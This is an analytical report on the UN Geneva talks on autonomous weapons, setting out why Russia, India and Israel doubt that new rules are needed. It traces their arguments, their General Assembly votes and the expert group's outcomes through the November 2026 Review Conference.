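# Russia, India and Israel as sceptics of new rules on autonomous weapons

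## The Geneva talks and the law they concern

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Throughout the talks, they have debated whether the existing law of war limits these weapons enough or states should negotiate a new treaty. Russia, India and Israel hold that existing law is enough, while most states favour a treaty. The dispute also concerns customary law, which is unwritten and can bind states that have signed no treaty. Some argue that customary law already requires human control over the use of force.

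### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun linked to a radar, as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, the radar measures the speed and course of whatever approaches, software compares the readings with a stored description of a hostile missile, and the gun fires if the two match. No one chooses which missile to shoot or when, because a missile covers the last few kilometres in seconds. A sailor watching the system can usually still stop it.

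The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, counts such guns as autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also includes landmines, so by its definition a weapon can be autonomous without any artificial intelligence. On the ICRC's account, autonomous weapons differ from others because the user cannot know in advance exactly what they will hit, or when and where. The definition excludes drones that fly themselves to a target their operator has chosen, and software that only helps a commander decide.

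The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a new rule would cover, so states that own or plan such weapons have a reason to dispute its wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group that conducts the talks, described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC's definition uses only "select" and "engage". Under the longer definition, a government could argue that a weapon is not covered if a person identifies the target, even if the machine then selects and engages it.

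A sharper disagreement was over whether to define the weapons by their purpose. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day of talks, in September 2026, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals to define the weapons by their design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A test of capability covers a gun that its crew normally fires by hand but that also has an automatic mode. If the test were purpose, the gun's owner could argue that it was not meant for automatic fire. The chair also distinguished weapons used against a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves from weapons that choose their own targets within a class. Only the second kind clearly remains within the definition.

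The word "lethal", which UN texts attach to these weapons, has critics. Boulanin points out in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and with what effect, and a system that only destroys radars raises many of the same problems. The 2025 draft addressed this by stating that a system still counts if someone can use it without killing anyone. It also allowed for states to exclude certain types of system later.

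### The rules of war at issue

Three rules on attacks in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, dominate the debate. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to try to spare civilians by checking the target, choosing the less harmful means, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

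To apply any of these rules, someone has to judge a particular situation, and situations change. A missile or a tank is a military target by its nature and stays one. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a target while it carries troops and stops being one when it goes back to carrying passengers. An attacker with an ordinary weapon looks at the bus and decides, but with an autonomous weapon the decision comes at activation, perhaps hours before the strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. In practice they can do that only by keeping the area small, the time short and the targets simple.

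Customary law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this ban would probably already cover a system that goes on learning after activation, so that its user cannot foresee what it will attack. This is a demanding reading of current law, and a sceptic can reply that if the law already forbids so much, new rules would add little. The ICRC answers that armies are loosening the limits they used to observe, and that without agreed limits their practice will weaken existing protections.

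The duty to review the legality of new weapons applies long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia is a party to the protocol, but India and Israel are not. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accordingly calls reviews a legal obligation for "many states".

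India and Israel are outside the protocol, but distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them as customary law. It is much less settled whether customary law also requires them to review new weapons. Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, made use of that uncertainty in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted the group's text on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. Turkey added that its acceptance did not mean that it recognised the text's "must" clauses as settled customary law.

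### How the talks work

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The convention itself contains few rules about weapons. States add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol of 1995, because states agreed on it before armies had brought such lasers into wide use. Russia, India and Israel all belong to the convention.

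Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if nobody objects, even if some states never expressly agree or speak. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that when the expert group adopted its report in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus. Yet by the morning of the last day, only 53 states had spoken in their own name at that session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

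The same rule gives each state a veto. In 2021, Boulanin recounts, objections prevented agreement on a substantive report, and the chair could only reissue the draft as a summary on his own responsibility. In 2022 the group reached consensus after cutting most of the substance. The rule also affects texts that succeed. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held in September 2026, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching last-minute changes to the latest report, but still called the result a solid basis for negotiations.

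Article 8 of the convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Any party may propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the others for their views. If a majority (currently 65 states) agrees, a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the convention may also attend. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, has pointed governments to this route. States that want a treaty could use it to begin negotiations, but it cannot force reluctant states to sign.

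The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The convention's 2016 Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and the group began work in 2017. Despite its name, it is a meeting of states, whose delegations include diplomats, lawyers and military officers. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons. No government in the talks disputes that principle, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

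In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept it. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group met for thirty days under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and worked from a draft that he revised after each round. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026 and passed it to the Review Conference that November. The conference ended without the clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that the ICRC (2026) had hoped for.

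### What supporters of new rules want

Most supporters favour a two-tier scheme that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's version is among the most specific. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit their targets, how long and where they operate, and their use near civilians. It would also require a person to supervise them and be able to step in.

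The group's own text follows the same outline but contains much less. The 2025 draft prohibited the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate or that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Existing law already forbids using such systems. For all other systems, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as limits on the types of target and the duration of an operation. In August 2026 the ICRC called the next version a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted both provisions included so that the text would do more than restate IHL.

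That objection concerns the main ambiguity in the two-tier idea. Boulanin observed of the 2022 talks that some governments see the two tiers as a clearer statement of existing law, while others want to go beyond existing law on grounds of ethics and human rights. China and a group of European states that included France and Germany put forward two-tier proposals that year without calling for a binding instrument, so support for the two tiers is a poor measure of support for a treaty.

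Figures on support for a treaty usually come from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. On 4 September 2026 it counted 130 states that had at some point expressed support for a legally binding instrument. A narrower group of 76 backed opening negotiations based on the expert group's text, and 70 of these were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. The latest count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is lower and dates from the middle of the November 2026 Review Conference.

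The drop from 130 to 98 need not mean that any state changed sides. The larger number is cumulative, and it must include states outside the convention, because the convention has only 128 parties and several of them oppose a treaty. Both counts come from campaigners who want a treaty, but they publish the names of the states in the September tallies, so a government could dispute its listing.

### Resolutions, treaties and custom

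Supporters of new rules have also taken the matter to the UN General Assembly in New York, where every member state has one vote and no single state can block a text. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament, so even states that vote for a resolution are not obliged to follow it. Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. States that voted against it are still bound by any law that already applied to them.

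Resolutions can still matter legally because they help to show what states believe the law is. Customary international law has two elements. The first is a general practice, which states must follow widely and consistently. The second is *opinio juris*, which means that states follow the practice because they believe the law requires or permits it, not just out of habit or convenience.

The rule of distinction is a settled example of customary law. The state practice behind it includes armies across the world instructing their soldiers to attack only combatants and military objectives. When a government is accused of bombing civilians, it typically denies the attack, calls it a mistake or insists that the target was military, rather than claiming a right to bomb civilians. These responses are good evidence of *opinio juris*, since they make sense only if the government accepts the rule. Even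 frequent violations do not abolish the rule as long as states keep treating them as violations. However, a state that objects openly and consistently while a new rule is forming may not be bound by it.

A rule of human control is harder to establish in this way. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons except mines in real time and can intervene. That looks like a general practice, but a navy may keep a sailor at the console because it thinks the law demands one or because it fears shooting down its own aircraft, and only the first reason counts towards custom. The practice looks the same either way, so lawyers have to turn to what governments say about it.

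## What Russia, India and Israel have argued

The sceptics argue that a treaty would add nothing. They say that international humanitarian law covers every weapon, whatever its technology, that its duties fall on people, who stay responsible for what their weapons do, and that governments review new weapons and reject the unlawful ones. They also say a treaty might come too early, before states agree on what they are regulating, or hold back technology that could make attacks more precise. Russia has made all of these arguments. India and Israel have made several, and India objects mainly to the timing.

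All three states set out their views in 2024, after the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect opinions. The United Nations (2024) published their replies in a single report, along with those of states that want new rules.

### Existing law and the people it binds

Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) called existing law "sufficient" and saw no need to modernise it for autonomous weapons. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the expert group, says that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to all weapons "of the past, present and future". Israel told the Secretary-General in May 2024 that IHL provides a sufficient framework for "any future use" of these weapons in armed conflict, a claim that extends to weapons not yet built.

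Critics accept that existing law applies but doubt that it is enough. Ireland argued in its 2024 reply that machines cannot replace the human, context-specific value judgements needed to comply with IHL, and that states need new rules to clarify how the law applies. China, which shares the sceptics' preference for the Geneva talks, saw considerable uncertainty about whether existing law is adequate. It doubted that current systems could tell targets apart or judge proportionality on a battlefield.

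The sceptics can answer that if a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, using it among civilians is already unlawful. Israel added that nobody can judge a weapon's legality from its capabilities alone, without knowing where its owner means to use it and what people contribute to the process. A crude system might be lawful against warships on the open sea and unlawful in a town. This is a good answer to the charge that the law has a gap, but a weaker one to Ireland, because two governments can interpret the same rule differently and each keep following its own interpretation.

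Russia wrote in 2018 that even an advanced system cannot work "without a human behind it", and placed responsibility on the officer who decides to use it. In its 2025 paper, India likewise left ultimate responsibility with the human operator or user. Cuba objected in 2024 that autonomy makes it difficult or impossible to attribute an unlawful act to any state or person. Unpredictable systems make this problem worse. If an officer sends a weapon to destroy tanks and it hits an ambulance because of a software fault that no one foresaw, the officer did not intend the strike and the programmer did not order it. Yet a war crimes conviction normally requires proof of intent or knowledge.

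In its 2024 submission, Russia replied by extending responsibility to developers and manufacturers. It added that the official who orders the use of a weapon must know enough about how it works, so an officer who launched a system without understanding it would be at fault. Israel treats responsibility and predictability as matters for other fields, such as criminal law and the law of state responsibility, and objects to turning them into rules of IHL. India asked the Geneva group in 2025 not to prejudge the responsibility of states, since other forums were discussing it. These replies leave open who would close any gap in responsibility. Costa Rica wanted decisions to be traceable to particular people, which would at least help investigators. Brazil complained in September 2026 that the expert group's final text omitted the reference to traceability found in every earlier version.

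### Weapon reviews

The sceptics rely on legal reviews to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. Russia's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) describes a nationwide system that checks prototypes at every stage of development and keeps checking the weapons while they are in service. The checks cover performance and environmental effects as well as compliance with Article 36.

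Outsiders cannot confirm this. Russia itself pointed out in 2024 that Article 36 does not prescribe how to conduct a review or oblige states to publish or share the results. It cited this as a reason why a common mandatory procedure is unnecessary, but a critic could cite the same facts as a reason to have one. Brazil argued as early as November 2017 that national reviews were not enough, according to a campaign group's summary of its speech in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*. Software adds another difficulty, because an update can change a weapon after it has passed review. In September 2026, France and the United States both listed reviews of modified systems among the questions the expert group had left open, according to a United Nations transcript.

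Russia argues that states should voluntarily exchange good practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets, and that more states should join Additional Protocol I. India and Israel are among the states that have not joined. India's 2025 paper supports voluntary testing and certification norms but does not mention the protocol.

### Definitions and precision

Russia and India have both said that states must know what an autonomous weapon is before they can regulate it. Ireland objected in 2024 that a fixed technical definition would soon go out of date, because autonomy is a feature of how a weapon functions and not a type of weapon.

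Events have since weakened the sceptics' argument. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a working characterisation of these weapons, which the United States said had "long eluded" it. A few days later Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. The lack of a definition was therefore not what kept Russia from accepting a treaty. Sceptics can still argue that a working characterisation is too loose for a binding text, and Turkey stated for the record that it considered this one descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

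All three states have claimed that autonomy could spare civilians. In a 2019 paper, Russia presumed that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators, whose errors it attributed to their mental and physical state and to their "ethical, religious or moral stance". It is odd to count a moral stance as a source of error, since a soldier's conscience may stop an unlawful order from being carried out. Ireland holds that human moral judgement keeps an attack lawful.

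By 2024 Russia was calling the benefit "common knowledge", but neither paper gives figures. Russia had also written in 2018 that no autonomous weapons were in operation. Its evidence for the benefit came from existing automated systems, which it insisted were not autonomous weapons.

The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, compares Russia's claim with its conduct in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than the year before. Mako concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enhanced weapons have so far done more to erode compliance with IHL than to strengthen it. The figures are only partly relevant, because some of the drones he describes were steered by a pilot over a fibre-optic cable, and Russian forces aimed them at civilians on purpose. These attacks show that precision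 does not protect people from an attacker who wants to hit them. They are little evidence of whether an autonomous weapon would make fewer mistakes than a soldier trying to obey the law. They are also a problem for supporters of human control, since the pilots had close control of these drones.

### Russia

Russia first argued that there was nothing yet to regulate. In a statement of 10 November 2017, quoted by Defense One (2017), it called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. In April 2018 it complained of speculation "divorced from reality". According to a summary by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Russia also described that year's talks as "extremely premature and speculative" but supported continuing them in 2019.

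Russia proposed a narrow definition in 2019 and repeated it almost word for word in 2024. It covers an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat or support missions without any involvement of the operator. Russia said outright that drones fall outside it. The exception for ordnance would arguably also exclude loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves by hitting it. In 2018, Russia had argued that defining the weapons by their ability to identify targets and give the command to strike would include highly automated systems that armies already had, and Russia wanted to keep those systems.

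Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but rejects a common standard for that control. In a 2018 paper it said it had no doubt about the need for human control, and in September 2026 its delegate called such control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. In 2018, 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026 Russia said that each state should decide on the form of control for itself. Its first reason was practical, as it doubted in 2018 that anyone could work out criteria for how "significant" human control must be. By 2021 it objected on principle, dismissing "meaningful human control" as a phrase with no general relevance to law that risked politicising the talks.

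Russia's 2024 submission takes a broad view of what counts as control. It lists limits on targets, duration and area, which supporters of a treaty also want, but it also lists reliable design, testing, trained staff and checks on the production process. One government could therefore meet this standard by having an operator supervise the weapon, and another by manufacturing it carefully. Russia does say that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch the weapon off, but it does not say that the upper level must be a person.

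Russia rejected new rules most explicitly in its 2021 working paper. It opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, and considered it premature even to negotiate rules of conduct. It also rejected the argument that the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" are enough by themselves to justify a ban. Latin American and Caribbean governments based their call for new rules partly on those principles at a 2023 conference in Costa Rica, and Russia repeated its objection in 2024.

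Russia compromised somewhat on the definition in September 2026, when it accepted a capability test close to the approach it had resisted since 2018. It did not change its position on the need for new law. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

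### India

India helped shape the talks before it became known as a sceptic. The Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits India with being instrumental in leading the group to its eleven guiding principles. The group drafted most of them under Gill and adopted the full set in 2019 under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. India has since treated the principles as the foundation for any further step, though they are not a statement of Indian policy, because a chair works for the whole group.

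India has also defended the CCW as the place to take that step. In its 2024 submission it argued that the convention balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns and brings together legal, military and technical experts. In September 2026 it added that the major military powers take part. On both occasions it warned against parallel sets of rules, an objection to moving the subject to another forum. Like Israel, it asks states not to stigmatise the technology, but its own reason is that emerging technologies can reduce poverty in developing countries.

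India calls a treaty premature but has not called it unnecessary. It has told the expert group that it favours legally binding instruments in arms control as a matter of principle, but that "much more work" must come before meaningful negotiations. It could meanwhile support a politically binding text based on the guiding principles. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, places the country "on the fence". India's position differs from Russia's because a state that objects to the timing can later agree to a treaty without contradicting itself. But India has not said how much work would be enough, so it can repeat the argument indefinitely.

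India's working paper of May 2025 goes further towards regulation than anything Russia has submitted. It supports a prohibition on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and appropriate regulations on the use of all others. The prohibition would cover only what is already unlawful. The exclusions are also wide, covering uncrewed vehicles and any weapon already in use with a person "in the loop" or "on the loop", which usually means a person who approves each attack or one who supervises and can step in. The paper counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if no person is involved at any stage of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Each state would implement the regulations according to its own policies.

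India also wanted the rules to cover only weapons designed for use against humans, arguing that the ethical problem is letting machines decide who dies. The ICRC would ban these weapons altogether.

India's wording on the human role changed during these years. In 2024 it quoted with approval the expert group's conclusion that "control" over these weapons is needed. Its May 2025 paper instead used the phrase "human judgement and oversight". On 2 September 2025 India (2025) questioned the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in the chair's draft, calling it a concept of a fundamental nature, and recalled that the group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. A year later it accepted a text that included both control and judgement, calling it a "strong and carefully balanced foundation". It then asked for more time to deliberate and for a forum where states could compare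 how they apply the agreed elements at home.

### Israel

Israel's position depends on the difference between judgement and control. Israel (2019) told the expert group on 26 March that human judgement "will always be an integral part of any process" involving these weapons. People exercise judgement when they design a weapon, test it, choose a mission and decide to launch, and all of that can happen before the weapon finds a target. Control, as many supporters of a treaty use the word, also includes the power to intervene after launch. Ireland, for example, wanted people to be able to interrupt and deactivate a system throughout its life.

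In its May 2024 submission, Israel turned this preference into a legal argument. It distinguished the primary rules of IHL, such as prohibitions on weapons and rules on targeting, from concepts that may help people follow those rules. Israel said that control, foreseeability and reliability are such concepts, and that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" over the use of weapons. It described human control as "not an end in and of itself". On this reasoning, a commander who can attack lawfully without supervising the weapon breaks no rule by leaving it unsupervised.

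The argument exposes a weakness in the phrase "human control", which states use without agreeing on how much control they mean. But human control can still be indispensable even if it is only a means. If, as Ireland believes, nobody can comply with IHL without the ability to stop a weapon, then the existing rules already require that ability in practice, whether or not it is called human control. Israel's own wording is compatible with this, since Israel accepts that control may be relevant to carrying out various obligations "in different circumstances".

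In its 2024 submission, Israel also made a cautious humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. It said they "may serve" humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity, and that armed forces can use them to uphold compliance with IHL. Israel made the same point about military AI in general in 2025. It gave no example in either statement.

Israel has consistently preferred the CCW. Later in 2019, in *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, Israel praised the group's latest report as proof that the convention was the right forum, and urged states to keep to the agreed mandate for discussion. In 2024 it warned that initiatives elsewhere could fragment the subject, and insisted that the talks stay limited to "lethal" systems. Israel did not clearly reverse its position between 2019 and 2024, but its emphasis shifted from describing what people will always do to denying that a particular duty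 exists.

### What all three accepted

Since 2017 the three states have joined a series of consensus texts. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the group concluded in its first report that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them.

Under the eleven guiding principles of 2019, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and this holds across the weapon's whole life cycle. *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, published in the Indian journal *Seminar*, summarises several of the other principles. The interaction between people and machines should ensure compliance with IHL, states may conduct their own legal reviews, and measures under the CCW should not hamper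 peaceful uses of the technology. The principles gave advocates of a treaty an agreed statement that responsibility stays with humans, but they also suited the sceptics because they mention neither a common standard of control nor a new legal instrument.

In 2023 the group went further and concluded that control over these weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". Russia, India and Israel did not block this conclusion. Israel's 2024 statement is compatible with it if control is needed as a way of obeying other rules and is not a rule itself. Russia could accept it because it does not say who decides what counts as control. The group also said that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

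The September 2026 report includes a requirement for "control and human judgement", which people may exercise directly or, as Italy noted, indirectly. In that phrase, "human" describes "judgement", the word that India and Israel prefer. Brazil regretted that the final version dropped references to reliability and predictability, and Cuba regretted the loss of the passage on ethics. Even so, the report is more detailed than anything the three states had accepted before, and both Russia and India asked the Review Conference to endorse it.

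## How they voted in New York and what they blocked in Geneva

Russia has opposed every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Israel has moved from abstention to opposition, and India from opposition to support.

| Vote | What the text asked for | Yes–no–abstain | Russia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152–4–11 | No | No | Abstained |
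| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | Consultations in New York in 2025 | 166–3–15 | No | Abstained | Abstained |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | Completion of the Geneva group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 | No | Yes | No |
| First Committee draft, 29 October 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | No | Not among the five noes | No |

Each resolution begins as a draft in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where all member states sit. The committee votes in October or November, and the full Assembly, called the plenary, usually votes again in December. The last row of the table shows a committee vote, and that draft becomes a resolution only if the plenary adopts it.

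Two records indicate that India voted yes in 2025. India (2025) told the committee in its explanation of vote that it had voted for the draft. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United Nations' summary of the plenary meeting, names every state that opposed the text or abstained, and India is not among them. India's vote in October 2026 is less clear. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, so India could have voted yes, abstained or stayed away.

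### Russia's objections

The official United Nations record shows that Russia opposed the 2023 draft as a whole and singled out four of its paragraphs. Russia explained its position at much greater length two years later, when its delegate said that the sponsors were pushing states towards treaty negotiations before they had agreed that a treaty was advisable, according to the transcript in United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia objected most to the paragraph that calls on the parties to the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which it saw as an attempt to rewrite the expert group's mandate.

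Russia's objection to the wording had some basis, since the 2023 mandate does not mention negotiations. But the Assembly cannot change that mandate, and a set of elements for an instrument is of little use unless states eventually negotiate one. Fifteen states, including Britain, Japan and Canada, had a similar worry but did not oppose the text. In a joint statement, they supported the call to finish the group's work but said any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and not prejudge the outcome.

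Russia also objected to New York as a venue. It did not want autonomous weapons on the Assembly's next agenda, because discussion there might put pressure on the Geneva group. Two days later, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), it said that a limited number of states had merely repeated well-known positions at the New York consultations of May 2025. Supporters of those meetings can reply that dozens of UN members do not belong to the CCW, but Russia said that those outside it may take part in Geneva too.

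Russia also objected to the draft's substance. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the passage in which the draft expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Russia thought it unacceptable to discuss the risks without the benefits, and it rejected ethical requirements as "abstruse or subjective".

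It also argued that international human rights law applies only in peacetime. However, the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the main treaty on civil and political rights still protects people in war, although the law of war determines when a killing in combat counts as arbitrary.

### Why India moved

India (2024) attributed its abstention on Resolution 79/62 largely to the choice of forum. It abstained on two paragraphs because it considered parallel mandates and processes a duplication of effort and resources. It voted against a third paragraph that referred to "contentious concepts" and widened the subject beyond lethal systems. It opposed a fourth because it considered human rights law and international criminal law to be outside the First Committee's remit. This last objection is narrower than Russia's, because it concerns which UN body should discuss human rights law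 and leaves open whether that law applies in war.

A year later India acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It did not say which changes it meant, but the most likely is that the 2025 text mainly asks the CCW's parties to finish the work they had already begun in Geneva. India's legal objections had also narrowed. India no longer mentioned criminal law, and it abstained on the paragraph about human rights law instead of voting against it.

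Other states' votes also suggest that the text changed more than India's policy did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine were among the fifteen states that abstained in the 2024 UN General Assembly vote, and none of them abstained or voted no in 2025. All but Ukraine had joined the British statement, which insisted on the CCW just as India did. If several states with the same concern drop their reservations in the same year, a change in the text is a better explanation than a change in Indian policy.

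India voted for the 2025 text even though it mentioned "future negotiations". That phrase sets no date, and India's explanation of its vote repeated the words "without prejudging its nature" from the expert group's mandate. India could therefore vote yes and still consider a treaty premature. That position is harder to reconcile with the 2026 draft's call to "advance to negotiations", so a yes vote from India on that draft would mean more than its yes in 2025.

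### Israel and the United States

Israel moved the other way on the same text. It had long asked states to keep the subject in the CCW, and the 2025 resolution came closer to that than the previous one, so Israel was probably objecting to the mention of negotiations. Speaking about cybersecurity on 6 November 2025, the day the committee voted, Israel said that there was no need for new legally binding instruments and that states must first build a common understanding of how existing law applies. It makes much the same argument about autonomous weapons.

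The United States may have influenced Israel's change. It voted for Resolution 79/62 in December 2024 and against Resolution 80/57 a year later, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Israel went from abstention to no over the same period, though the timing does not prove that the two coordinated. Washington's stated reasons are much broader than Israel's. The American delegate opposed a companion resolution on military AI by saying the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", an objection that would apply to almost any text on the subject.

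Israel and Russia also opposed the companion resolution, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5. They voted against another resolution, passed by 118 votes to 9, that demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. India opposed neither. The nuclear vote is weak evidence that Israel or Russia rejects human control, because France and Britain also voted no, even though they had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution tied its demand to the total elimination of those weapons, which gave nuclear powers a separate reason to oppose it.

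### Votes on single paragraphs

Before the Assembly votes on a whole text, any member can ask for separate votes on parts of it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records the 2025 results for eleven paragraphs of the resolution on autonomous weapons, the same eleven that Russia had said it would oppose or abstain on.

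Of the eleven paragraphs voted on separately, the call to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" received the fewest yes votes in plenary, with 138 in favour, 5 against and 14 abstentions. The resolution as a whole received 26 more yes votes, but that gap exaggerates the doubts about negotiating, because 20 fewer states voted on this paragraph than on the whole. Turnout was about as low for the other ten paragraphs, which received between 140 and 150 yes votes each. India expressed no reservation about the call in its explanation.

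The paragraph on international law, including human rights law, passed with no votes against and nine abstentions. Russia had announced that it would abstain on that paragraph. It had also said it would vote against the opening paragraph, which only recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, and that paragraph received one vote against.

States did not vote separately on the paragraph about the role of humans in the use of force. Israel and Russia voted against it only as part of the whole resolution, and Russia did not list it among the paragraphs it objected to. India accepted it along with the rest of the text.

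### The Geneva talks from 2021 to September 2026

Five or six votes against a resolution cannot stop it in New York, but a single objection can block a decision in Geneva, where no roll call records who objected. Much of the bargaining also happens in private, so the evidence about who blocked what comes from working papers, public statements and the accounts of people close to the talks.

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference met in December 2021, shortly after the expert group had failed to agree on a substantive report. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to open negotiations, but it instead renewed the group's mandate and told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Russia is the best-documented opponent because it had put its opposition to a binding instrument in writing that year. The United States also resisted a treaty and argued that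 December for a non-binding code of conduct.

The sceptics let the expert group's report pass in September 2026. The dispute is over how much was removed from it first. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down and blames Russia and the United States, which he says eroded the text piece by piece. Complaints from Brazil and Cuba about missing passages support his claim that the report was watered down, but they do not show which delegation removed what. The Express Tribune carried a more hopeful description of the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

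Consensus texts are a poor guide to what each government wanted, because a state that weakens a text and then accepts it appears in the record as part of the consensus. They do show the most that every government was willing to accept at the time. In September 2026, Russia was not willing to accept a commitment to negotiate.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a draft mandate to consider. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, had circulated it in October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations on a protocol in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028. Seven states from several regions had wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

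Russia delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over observers' rights. A year earlier, Russia had cited outsiders' participation as a reason for keeping the subject in Geneva, and had said that campaign groups, academics and companies should not take part on an equal footing with states.

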